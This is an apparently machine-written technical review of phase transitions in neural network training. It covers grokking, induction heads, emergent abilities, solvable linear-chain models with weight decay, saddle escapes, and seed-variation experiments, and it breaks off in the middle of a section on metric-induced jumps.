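# Discontinuous and continuous transitions in neural network training: how to tell them apart and whether they can be predicted

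## What counts as a transition in a training run

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its behaviour. Most abilities improve gradually during training, but some appear within a short stretch of a run, or are missing from one model and present in the next larger one. Researchers often call such a change a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water boiling or iron losing its magnetism. Physicists distinguish discontinuous transitions, in which a system jumps between two states, from continuous ones, in which a single state changes smoothly. The difference matters for prediction. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that fluctuations grow before a continuous transition but need not do so before a discontinuous one.

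Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. At each step, gradient descent computes, usually from a small batch of examples, which slight change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest, and applies that change. The initial weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of the same experiment with different random choices. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and take many of their measurements on those copies afterwards. Many also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. It is a common form of regularisation, the general term for methods that favour simpler solutions.

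### Three examples

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, where counting starts again from 0 after 96. For division, they trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half. It answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little progress on the unseen equations until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect on them only near step 1,000,000. They called this late and apparently sudden generalisation grokking. They chose conditions that lengthen the delay. This run did not use weight decay, although in their other experiments weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most alternatives. The delay was also typical of datasets close to the smallest from which the network generalised at all. With more data, training and test accuracy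 rose more nearly together.

The formation of induction heads is an example from language models. These models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head continues repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. This difference rose from below 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss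 had a visible bump there. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change and tentatively compared it to melting ice.

Performance can also jump between models of different sizes. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report that OpenAI's GPT-3 had an accuracy on three-digit addition of less than 1% with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights), 8% with 13 billion, and 80% with 175 billion. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases and defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They too used the term phase transition, for a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Their usage does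 not involve competing states or distinguish continuous from discontinuous transitions.

### Order parameters, control parameters and the two kinds of transition

Physicists study a transition by varying one quantity, the control parameter, and measuring another, the order parameter. The control parameter might be temperature. The order parameter is a number that summarises which state the system is in, such as the density of water or the magnetisation of iron. For a neural network, the control parameter might be regularisation strength, amount of data or model size, and the order parameter might be test accuracy or the strength of some learned feature. Lavie and colleagues study a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token. Their control parameter is the number of training examples, and their order parameters measure how much of the attention pattern consists of copying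 and how much consists of attending to everything equally. They also require that, in a large system, the probable states concentrate around definite values of the order parameter. Test accuracy, the usual choice in experiments, is not guaranteed to meet this requirement.

At sea level, water boils at 100 °C and its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. Liquid and vapour are both stable at that temperature and can coexist. The liquid is the preferred state below that temperature, and the vapour is preferred above it. This is a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, in which the order parameter of the preferred state jumps because a different state is now preferred. The old state need not become unstable at the same moment. Clean water in a smooth vessel can stay liquid several degrees above its boiling point. It is then metastable, which means it is stable against small disturbances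 although a better state exists.

Iron, by contrast, loses its magnetisation gradually as it warms, reaching zero at about 770 °C without a jump. It has no separate non-magnetic state to jump to. Close to that temperature, the pull back towards equilibrium weakens, so fluctuations grow and disturbances take longer to die out. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition, in which the order parameter (here, the magnetisation) grows from zero without a break as the iron cools, though it can still grow very fast. In the simplest theory, the magnetisation increases as the square root of the distance below the critical temperature. The curve is therefore vertical where it leaves zero, and at a hundredth of a given distance the magnetisation is already a tenth of its value at the full distance.

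Lavie and colleagues distinguish both discontinuous and continuous transitions from a crossover, a rapid change that remains smooth however large the system becomes. A crossover can be sharp enough in a finite experiment to be mistaken for a transition.

### Why a steep curve is not enough

Strictly, phase transitions exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In any finite one the average order parameter is a smooth function of the control parameter, including where theory predicts a jump. Suppose two states have costs $s_1$ and $s_2$, with lower being better, and let $\Lambda$ stand for the size of the system. The ratio of their probabilities is then approximately

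$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} \approx e^{-\Lambda (s_1 - s_2)}.$$

If the first state is better by 0.01 and $\Lambda$ is 100, it is only about 2.7 times as probable as the second, and both will appear in repeated measurements. If $\Lambda$ is 10,000, the factor is $e^{100}$ and the second state is never seen in practice. In a small system, the average changes gradually from one state's value to the other's over a range of settings, and this range narrows to a jump only as the system grows. A discontinuous transition, a continuous transition and a crossover can all produce the same steep but rounded curve in the average.

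Whether a rise looks abrupt also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose accuracy climbs in a straight line from zero at the start of training to 100% at step 1,000,000. On a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same width, accuracy stays below 10% for the first five factors of ten and climbs the rest of the way in the sixth. The same effect applies to the grokking run of Power and colleagues. Its rise between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 fills a sixth of a logarithmic axis but nine tenths of a linear one, where the delay before it fills only the first tenth. The rise may still include a steeper stretch. The GPT-3 results also look less abrupt on a linear axis. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, the model grew about thirteenfold and its accuracy tenfold, which is slower than proportional growth. Only the near-zero scores of the smaller versions fall clearly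 below a proportional line.

Induction heads do better on this test, at least when measured against the whole run. For the large models of Olsson and colleagues, the window lies in the first one or two per cent of training, but it lasts as long as all the training before it. Whether 2.5 billion tokens is "sudden" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the whole run or with the training that came before. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) deliberately looked for transitions on a linear axis. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and report a break in the statistics of the words it produces that does not appear in the loss curves. The evidence comes from one small model and a set of statistics devised for the purpose, and such a break would be evidence only about abruptness.

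Sparse checkpoints can make a gradual rise look like a jump if it fits between two checkpoints, and they can make a jump look gradual when a plot connects the points with a line. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models, which they count as a weakness because two changes can easily seem simultaneous at that resolution. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could not use the public OLMo models because the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the induction heads have probably already formed.

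The score can exaggerate or hide a jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the dispute over this in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

### What the horizontal axis measures

Researchers describe transitions along at least four axes. The first is training steps, where every point is the same network at a later moment. Even these steps can be counted in either weight updates or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the onset of induction heads to batch size $B$ and context size $C$, the length of text that the model sees at once. The number of updates before onset scales as $B^{-0.37}C^{-0.62}$ and the number of tokens as $B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of updates before onset by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%, so which of the two runs has the later onset depends on the unit.

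When performance is plotted against model size, each point is a separate network with its own training run. Larger models have usually also been trained with more computation, and Wei and colleagues suggest that emergence may be best viewed as a function of many correlated variables. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that learn addition and are then tested on longer numbers than they trained on. Whether their performance jumps or rises steadily with model size can depend on the random seed.

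The amount of data is a cleaner control parameter, as long as every run has time to finish. In one task studied by Power and colleagues, when the training set held 25 to 30% of all equations, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. If the trend held, removing five points would multiply that time by five to eight. An experimenter who stops every run at the same step will therefore find a sharp threshold in the amount of data, partly because some runs with less data were stopped before they could generalise.

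The remaining axis is regularisation strength. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) derives a series of discontinuous transitions along it for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first, with a jump at each. Each value of this control parameter has its own loss function and set of stable states, which makes this axis the closest to transitions in physics.

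### A path in time and a change of equilibrium

To classify a transition, physicists hold the control parameter fixed, wait for the system to settle, measure the order parameter, then change the control parameter slightly and repeat. The resulting curve shows how the settled state depends on the control parameter, not how the system changes over time. An ordinary training run instead follows a single path through the space of possible weights. The loss function usually stays the same throughout, so the weights change without any outside quantity crossing a threshold.

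A network can learn abruptly without a transition in the physicist's sense. It may linger near a point where the gradient vanishes and then leave quickly, which is called a saddle escape, while the set of stable states stays the same. A transition can also occur without abrupt learning if more data makes a new state the best one but every run remains in the old state, like water that stays liquid above its boiling point.

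For each amount of data, Lavie and colleagues calculate the most probable attention pattern, "separately from whether an optimizer reaches it", and then check the prediction by randomly sampling networks and by ordinary training. They warn that training does not follow a straight downhill path on the calculated landscape, because gradient descent changes the weights, while the landscape is defined over attention patterns.

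Other work applies the vocabulary of phase transitions to changes over training time. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a "second-order" transition early in training because connections between correlated neurons multiply and then thin out smoothly while a measure of fluctuations peaks. The effect fades in larger models, whereas a true phase transition should sharpen as the system grows. The label is therefore based on the shape of some curves and on an analogy.

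The analogy holds under certain assumptions. Some quantity that changes gradually during training, such as the amount of data seen so far, must act as the control parameter, and the network must settle much faster than that quantity changes. For a discontinuous transition to occur when a second state becomes more favourable than the current one, the randomness of training must also be strong enough to move the network between them. Finally, researchers must be able to increase some measure of size, because they can distinguish a transition from a crossover only by observing how the behaviour changes as size grows.

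Whether a change can be forecast is a separate question from whether it is abrupt or discontinuous. The definition that Wei and colleagues adopted includes surprise, yet induction heads form abruptly and at a fairly predictable time. Aoyama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.986 between the observed token count at onset and the count calculated from batch and context size, both known before training starts. Their formula does not identify the kind of transition, and it draws on earlier runs, which may not exist for a new ability. Three questions therefore need separate evidence: whether the change is abrupt, on a stated axis and with checkpoints close enough together to tell; whether it is discontinuous, continuous, or not a phase transition at all; and whether it could have been predicted, either from earlier runs or from what was measurable beforehand in the same run.

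## What solvable models predict

For a few very simple neural networks, researchers can calculate exactly every stable state and the path training takes towards it. These solvable models show what each kind of transition should look like when its cause is known. A chain of identical weights is enough for most of the argument. It has a continuous transition with two weights and a discontinuous one with three. Without regularisation, both chains learn abruptly even though neither has a transition.

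### A chain of weights

The chain multiplies its input by one weight after another, $D$ times, with no nonlinear functions in between. If every weight equals $w$, the output is $w^D$ times the input. The task is to multiply the input by a target $s$, which expresses how strongly the output depends on the input in the training data. The loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s - w^D\right)^2 + \tfrac{D}{2}\,\beta w^2 .$$

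The first term is the error, and the second is weight decay with strength $\beta$, which adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta w^2$ for each of the $D$ weights. The control parameter is $\beta$, and the order parameter is the learned strength $a = w^D$, which is zero when the chain has learned nothing and $s$ when it has learned the task perfectly. Treating the weights as equal loses little, because weight decay makes them equal in size. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between the squares of any two weights shrinks as $e^{-2\beta t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

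Multiplying out the square gives

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - s\,w^D + \tfrac{1}{2}w^{2D} + \tfrac{D}{2}\,\beta w^2 .$$

When $w$ is small, the lowest powers of $w$ dominate. With $D$ weights, the gain from learning is $s\,w^D$ and the penalty is proportional to $w^2$. With a single weight, the gain is proportional to $w$, so it always exceeds the penalty near zero, and the best weight is $s/(1+\beta)$, which shrinks smoothly as $\beta$ grows but never reaches zero. With two weights, both terms are proportional to $w^2$, so the one with the larger coefficient is larger. With three or more weights, the penalty always exceeds the gain close to zero, even if a much better state exists further away.

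Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved this dependence on depth for linear networks with a single output, and used a chain like this one to explain it. They count hidden layers, the layers between input and output, so a chain of $D$ weights has $D-1$ of them. Linear regression, with no hidden layer, has no transition. One hidden layer gives a second-order transition, and two or more give a first-order one. They define the order of a transition using the loss of the best state, plotted against the strength of weight decay. A transition is first-order if the slope of this curve jumps, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps.

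### Two weights: a continuous transition

For $D = 2$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = 2w\left(w^2 - s + \beta\right),$$

which vanishes at $w = 0$ and, if $\beta < s$, also where

$$w^2 = s - \beta .$$

As $\beta$ rises towards $s$, the learned strength $a = w^2$ falls linearly to zero at $\beta = s$, without a jump. The weight $w$ falls as $\sqrt{s - \beta}$. With $s = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the learned strength from 0.1 to 0.01 and the weight from 0.32 to 0.1. A plot of the weight therefore looks much steeper near the transition than a plot of the learned strength, although both describe the same states.

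The loss of the best state is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s-\beta)^2$ below the transition and $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2$ above it. Its slope with respect to $\beta$ is $s - \beta$ below the transition, which shrinks to zero at the transition, and the slope remains zero above it. The slope is therefore continuous, but its rate of change jumps from $-1$ to $0$, which makes the transition second-order by Ziyin and Ueda's definition.

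The two states are never both stable at the same $\beta$. Below $\beta = s$, the state $w = 0$ is unstable and any small positive weight grows, while above $\beta = s$ it is the only stationary point. Slowly raising $\beta$ and then lowering it therefore traces the same curve both ways, as long as the network has time to settle at each value and a little noise keeps the weight from staying at exactly zero.

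Training takes longer to settle the closer $\beta$ is to the transition at $\beta = s$. Above the transition, a small disturbance to $w = 0$ decays as $e^{-(\beta - s)t}$. With $s = 1$, it takes 10 units of time to shrink by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) at $\beta = 1.1$, and 100 units at $\beta = 1.01$. Below the transition, disturbances to the learned state decay as $e^{-2(s-\beta)t}$, which slows down in the same way. At $\beta = s$, the weight shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead of exponentially. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* derives the same law for full networks with one hidden layer. If training is noisy, fluctuations also grow as $\beta$ approaches $s$ from either side.

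### Three weights: a discontinuous transition

Take $D = 3$ and $s = 1$. Close to zero the loss is approximately

$$L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{2}\,\beta w^2 - w^3 ,$$

and for small enough $w$ the squared term exceeds the cubed one. So $w = 0$ is a local minimum for every positive $\beta$, however small. Any other stationary point must satisfy

$$\beta = w - w^4 .$$

The right-hand side rises from zero to a maximum of about 0.472, where $w^3 = 0.25$, and then falls back to zero at $w = 1$. The equation therefore has two solutions for any $\beta$ below 0.472. The larger is a minimum, the learned state, and the smaller is the top of a barrier that separates the learned state from $w = 0$. The two solutions merge at 0.472, which is the stability limit of the learned state, and above that value the learned state no longer exists.

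The learned state stops having the lowest loss earlier. Setting its loss equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}$, the loss at $w = 0$, gives $3\beta = 2w - w^4$. Combining this with $\beta = w - w^4$ gives $w^3 = 0.5$, so $w \approx 0.794$ and $\beta \approx 0.397$.

| $\beta$ | Weight at the top of the barrier | Learned strength $w^3$ in the learned state | Loss of the learned state | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
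| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.145 | learned |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.278 | learned |
| 0.397 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.500 | both equal |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.546 | $w = 0$ |
| 0.472 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.563 | $w = 0$ |

At $\beta \approx 0.397$, the learned strength of the best state jumps from 0.5 to 0. For a chain of $D$ weights the jump is $s(D-2)/(D-1)$, which is zero for two weights, half the target for three and two thirds for four. The loss is continuous there because both states have a loss of 0.5, but its slope with respect to $\beta$ drops from about 0.94 to 0. Ziyin and Ueda proved that the lowest possible loss changes continuously with weight decay in any network of finite depth, including nonlinear ones. So if a slight change in weight decay makes the final training loss jump, some of the runs must have ended in a state that was not the best.

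Both states are stable at every $\beta$ between 0 and 0.472. At 0.397, where the two states have equal loss, the barrier between them is only 0.034 high, but gradient descent without noise cannot cross even a small barrier. This produces hysteresis. As $\beta$ slowly increases, a trained chain stays in the learned state past 0.397, where that state becomes metastable, and collapses to zero only at 0.472. Reducing the weight decay again does not restore what the chain had learned. The chain stays at $w = 0$ all the way down, because that state is stable for every positive $\beta$. Noise narrows the hysteresis loop by carrying some runs over the barrier early.

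At a fixed $\beta$, the outcome of an ordinary run depends on its initial weights. Without noise, a run learns only if its initial weight lies beyond the top of the barrier, which requires $\beta$ below about 0.1 from $w = 0.1$ and below about 0.2 from $w = 0.2$. Training many chains from small weights would therefore show a sharp threshold, but the initial weights would determine its position, which would be far from 0.397. Ziyin and Ueda found this sensitivity in networks with two hidden layers, drawing the initial weights with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01. Over a wide range of weight decay, one of the two choices left the network stuck in a local minimum. The larger initial weights tended to lead to the learned state and the smaller ones to zero.

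There is no sign in either state of when the other becomes better. At $\beta = 0.397$, small disturbances decay at a rate of 0.40 around $w = 0$ and 0.79 around the learned state, so recovery is quick in both. The decay rate around the learned state falls to zero only at the stability limit, $\beta = 0.472$. A slow increase in $\beta$ would therefore give some warning before the collapse, unless noise pushes the chain out of the metastable state first.

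### Several features at once

Real data contain more than one relationship between inputs and outputs. In a linear network, the singular value decomposition separates these relationships into independent features, each with a strength called its singular value. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* shows that, under certain assumptions, the loss of a deep linear network splits into one term per singular value, each with the same form as the chain above, so every feature has its own transition. These transitions are all continuous with one hidden layer, where each feature vanishes when $\beta$ reaches its singular value, and all discontinuous with more hidden layers.

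The paper's standard example has three features with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Its formulas give the following values of $\beta$ for them:

| Strength of the feature | One hidden layer: feature vanishes | Two hidden layers: learned state stops being the best | Two hidden layers: learned state disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 |
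| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

In the simulations, the researchers started without weight decay and gradually increased it. Under this procedure, a network with two hidden layers and little noise should keep each learned feature even after keeping it is no longer optimal. The jumps should therefore appear near the values in the last column rather than those in the column before it.

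The exact results require the correlations among inputs to align with the features that link inputs to outputs. They also assume unlimited data, hidden layers at least as wide as the input and output, and noiseless training in infinitely small steps. Without this alignment, the features rotate as weight decay changes, and the loss no longer splits into independent chains. With one hidden layer, learning still begins exactly at the largest singular value. For the remaining transitions, the paper relies on numerical results, which show the same pattern.

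When data is limited, each random sample has slightly different singular values, so its transitions lie at slightly different points. When the researchers averaged results over 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the transitions looked smeared out. An average over datasets can thus resemble a crossover even if every network has a sharp transition.

Nonlinear networks partly follow the theory. The researchers trained 20 networks with two hidden layers and the smooth activation function tanh on Gaussian data, and found jumps close to the linear predictions. This is a mild test because a linear network can already solve that task optimally. In sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they found that the effective number of independent directions in the weights changed in distinct jumps under strong weight decay, but the sudden onsets disappeared below $\beta \approx 0.02$.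 Ziyin and Ueda found a second-order transition in tanh networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in those with two. They caution that the theory may not apply to networks with the common ReLU activation function, because it has a kink at zero, where the theory assumes a smooth loss.

Even a chain described by a single number has a sharp transition in these calculations, because they leave out the noise that rounds transitions in finite systems. The 2026 paper does not establish whether the cascade would still be sharp with noise in the limit of very large networks.

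### Abrupt learning without a transition

Ziyin and Ueda also replaced ordinary weight decay with a penalty that grows as a higher power of the weights. Near zero, this penalty is too weak to outweigh the gain from learning, so the unlearned state was no longer a local minimum. It remained a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions, and training still took a long time to leave it. A slow start followed by fast learning therefore does not require a metastable state.

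Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for linear networks without regularisation. With one hidden layer and a single feature, it amounts to the two-weight chain with $\beta = 0$. Each weight then changes at the rate $dw/dt = w(s - w^2)$. Because $a = w^2$, the learned strength obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

Learning is slow at first because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. It is slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve

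$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. With $s = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, the learned strength reaches half its final value at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 999 \approx 3.45$. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 81 \approx 2.2$.

The starting value affects only the length of the plateau. If $a_0$ is 0.000001, the midpoint moves to 6.9 but the rise still takes 2.2. Each further tenfold reduction in $a_0$ delays the same curve by about 1.15. On a plot of the whole run, the rise looks steeper because it takes up less of the time axis. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) note that the transition can become arbitrarily sharp in this relative sense as the initial weights approach zero. They compare it with a network without a hidden layer, where the learned strength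 approaches its final value exponentially from the start, with no plateau.

Throughout such a run, $a = 0$ is unstable and $a = s$ is stable. Because neither point changes stability, the run is a saddle escape, not a continuous or discontinuous transition. We can also infer little from its curve about what would happen if the experimenter varied $\beta$. With weight decay, the equation for two weights becomes $da/dt = 2a(s - \beta - a)$. The final strength depends continuously on $\beta$, but every run with $\beta < s$ still follows an S-shaped curve, which only becomes slower as $\beta$ increases. At $\beta = 0.9$, a run that starts from 0.001 needs about 23 units of time to reach half its final strength, compared with 3.45 at $\beta = 0$. An experimenter who stopped every run after 10 units would therefore underestimate the threshold in $\beta$.

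#### What can be measured on the plateau

While $a$ is small, it grows as $a_0 e^{2st}$, so its logarithm rises linearly. With $a_0 = 0.001$ and $s = 1$, the value of $a$ grows more than sevenfold by $t = 1$, while the loss falls by only about 1.3 per cent. In this model, two accurate measurements of $a$ are enough to forecast when it will reach the midpoint. The growth rate gives $s$, and the current value of $a$ then gives the remaining time, which is about 2.45 units at $t = 1$.

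Such a forecast requires knowing which feature to measure, which may be impossible for an ability nobody has seen yet. Noise can also hide the early growth. When Ziyin and Ueda started networks with all weights at zero and added noise to every step, the weights at first grew only as the square root of time, as in a random walk, and fast learning began much later.

Depth makes extrapolation harder. With three weights, Saxe and colleagues' general formula gives

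$$\frac{da}{dt} = 3a^{4/3}(s - a),$$

and the relative growth rate now increases along the plateau. With $s = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$, extrapolating the initial growth rate as an exponential would put the midpoint at about 21, but it comes at 9.1. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2.0, nearly the same as with two weights. The delay also depends much more on the start. Halving the initial weights adds 0.7 to the delay with two weights and 10 with three, so runs from different seeds should differ more in their timing.

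#### Several plateaus

If the data contain several features, each follows its own S-shaped curve. Stronger features are learned first, because a feature of strength $s$ takes a time roughly proportional to $1/s$ to learn. For strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 and a starting value of 0.001, the curves reach their midpoints at times of about 3.6, 5.7 and 9.5. The loss falls in steps, and the features appear in the same order as they would if an experimenter reduced the weight decay. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* describes its transitions as a static counterpart of this process. A staircase in the loss is therefore not enough to tell whether the network passed a series of saddle points or moved between metastable states.

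Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of a linear network and a tanh network, both starting from small random weights. It approximated both reasonably well, though they expect the agreement for nonlinear networks to depend on the task. A similar mechanism may explain the sudden formation of induction heads. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to predict from a few recent tokens and from repeated patterns further back. The model first partly learns to use the recent tokens, then stays on a plateau, and then quickly forms an induction head. The paper attributes the delay partly to how parameters enter the loss. Those that enter at low order are learned quickly, while those that enter only in products of several parameters are learned slowly. This resembles the chain, where the gradient for each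 weight is a product of the others. The analysis shows that an induction head can form abruptly in a simplified model with no change in a control parameter, but it doesn't show that large language models work the same way.

### Telling the three cases apart

The difference between a saddle point and a metastable state matters most on a plateau, where the loss curve may look the same in both cases. A run near a saddle point leaves it even without noise, after a time that depends on its starting weights. A run in a metastable state needs noise to leave, and if the noise is weak, the waiting time is random and varies between otherwise identical runs by about as much as its average. An experimenter could test which case applies by continuing training from a checkpoint on the plateau with the noise removed, for example by computing each gradient on all the data. A run near a saddle point should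 still leave the plateau, while one in a metastable state should stay on it.

The loss curve may be another clue. In Ziyin and Ueda's simulations with added noise, the loss of networks with one hidden layer fell steadily from the start. In deeper networks it first rose slowly and then dropped sharply, which they interpret as crossing a barrier. The rise may be hard to see in practice. In the three-weight chain, when the two states are equally good, it would be at most 0.034, or about 7 per cent of the loss.

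The predictions below assume weak noise. Those about the two transitions also assume that the network has time to settle at each value of the control parameter.

| | Discontinuous transition | Continuous transition | Saddle escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes across seeds** | Two separate clusters near the transition, if different starts or noise lead runs into both states | One cluster, whose centre moves away from zero without a jump | The same final state for all seeds, reached at different times; if all runs stop at the same step during the jump, they can resemble two clusters |
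| **Hysteresis** | Yes, over the range where both states are stable | None, though slow settling near the transition can imitate it | None, because the stable states do not change |
| **Fluctuations** | Moderate within each state until its stability limit; large if both states are pooled | Grow as the transition approaches, from both sides | Differences between seeds grow on the plateau and are largest during the jump |
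| **Relaxation time** | Finite where the states exchange rank; grows without limit at a stability limit | Grows without limit at the transition | No recovery to measure in the unstable direction; with two weights, disturbances grow at a constant rate on the plateau |
| **Warning** | None where the states exchange rank, and none is guaranteed before a jump caused by noise; possible during a slow approach to a stability limit | Growing fluctuations and slower recovery | No slowing of recovery, but the growing feature is measurable if one knows where to look |

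## Training the same model from many seeds

Solvable models predict that runs differing only in their seed can end in two separate clusters near a discontinuous transition. To look for these clusters, an experimenter trains dozens or hundreds of copies of one model size on one dataset, each with a different seed, and examines the whole distribution of final scores instead of the mean. A mean accuracy of 50% could come from copies that each answer half the questions correctly, or from a bimodal distribution in which half the copies answer every question correctly and the rest answer none correctly.

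The number of runs limits how precisely an experimenter can estimate the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the observed rate is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points with 200 runs and by about 16 with 10. Even if all ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Addition and counting

In the 2026 revision of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The input included hints about the position of each digit, and the networks wrote their answers starting with the units digit. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In a second task, the networks counted from one number to another, with training sequences of up to 30 numbers and test sequences of 60. For each model size, the researchers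 trained 200 seeds on addition and 250 on counting. They varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately.

The smallest addition models all failed on the longer numbers. A second cluster of highly accurate runs suddenly appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues found no intermediate stage in which the distribution drifted upwards and gradually split in two. They interpret the size at which the distribution becomes bimodal as the minimum capacity that the task requires. The exact threshold in depth is less certain, because an appendix lists the two-layer addition models among the most strongly bimodal.

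Above the threshold, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy grew steadily with size, and so did the mean accuracy of those runs. But the most common outcome jumped from failure to success at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead someone who trains only one model per size. Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of seeds succeed at four successive sizes. The average rises evenly, but the most common outcome switches from failure to success between the second size and the third. With one run per size, about 54% of researchers would see a single jump, at a size that depends on luck. Another 39% would see the ability appear at one size and disappear at a larger one. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because it produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different shapes.

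In the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose again as the researchers added heads to four-layer networks. This happened because the share of successful runs, defined as those above 50% accuracy, fell and then recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly up to the length they had trained on, but none could count further, no matter how wide they were.

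### Language models with partly new weights

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They did this with 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

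When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher. The gap between the clusters therefore mostly reflects whether a copy has learned to answer in the required format, which it can do without knowing anything about the subject of the question.

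The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no failing cluster at 10%. The researchers attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model. The sample size is also unclear, because the main text gives 80 copies per mixture for both models, while an appendix gives 20 for the larger one.

These copies shared most of their starting weights, so none was an independent pretraining run. The original model could already answer MMLU questions, so the experiment measures how reliably a damaged model recovers a skill under limited training. The outcomes might vary more, or less, if every copy had to learn the skill from scratch.

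### Two rules that fit the same data

For their third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial English sentences, with 80 seeds per setting. The task was to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary, "does", so the question should begin "Does my unicorn". A network that moves the first auxiliary instead will begin with "Doesn't". All the questions in the training data fit both rules, and only the test sentences distinguish them, so a network that has learned the wrong rule can do perfectly in training and score 0% on the test.

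The training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy. Some of them had one clause nested inside another, which favours the correct rule. When 10% had this structure, mean test accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, but individual seeds scored either 0% or 80–100%. Some seeds still learned the wrong rule even when all the copied statements favoured the correct one. When 90% of the copied statements had nested clauses, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy, which means that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and the rest scored 0%.

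Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to the coexisting states of a discontinuous transition, because the runs in both clusters fully solve the training task. A run that scores 0% has learned a different rule, whereas an addition network in the failing cluster may not have finished learning. The final scores do not show whether a run with the wrong rule would have kept it with further training.

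### Whether the score creates the jump

A jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the network. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps between model sizes come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer consists of $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

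$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L .$$

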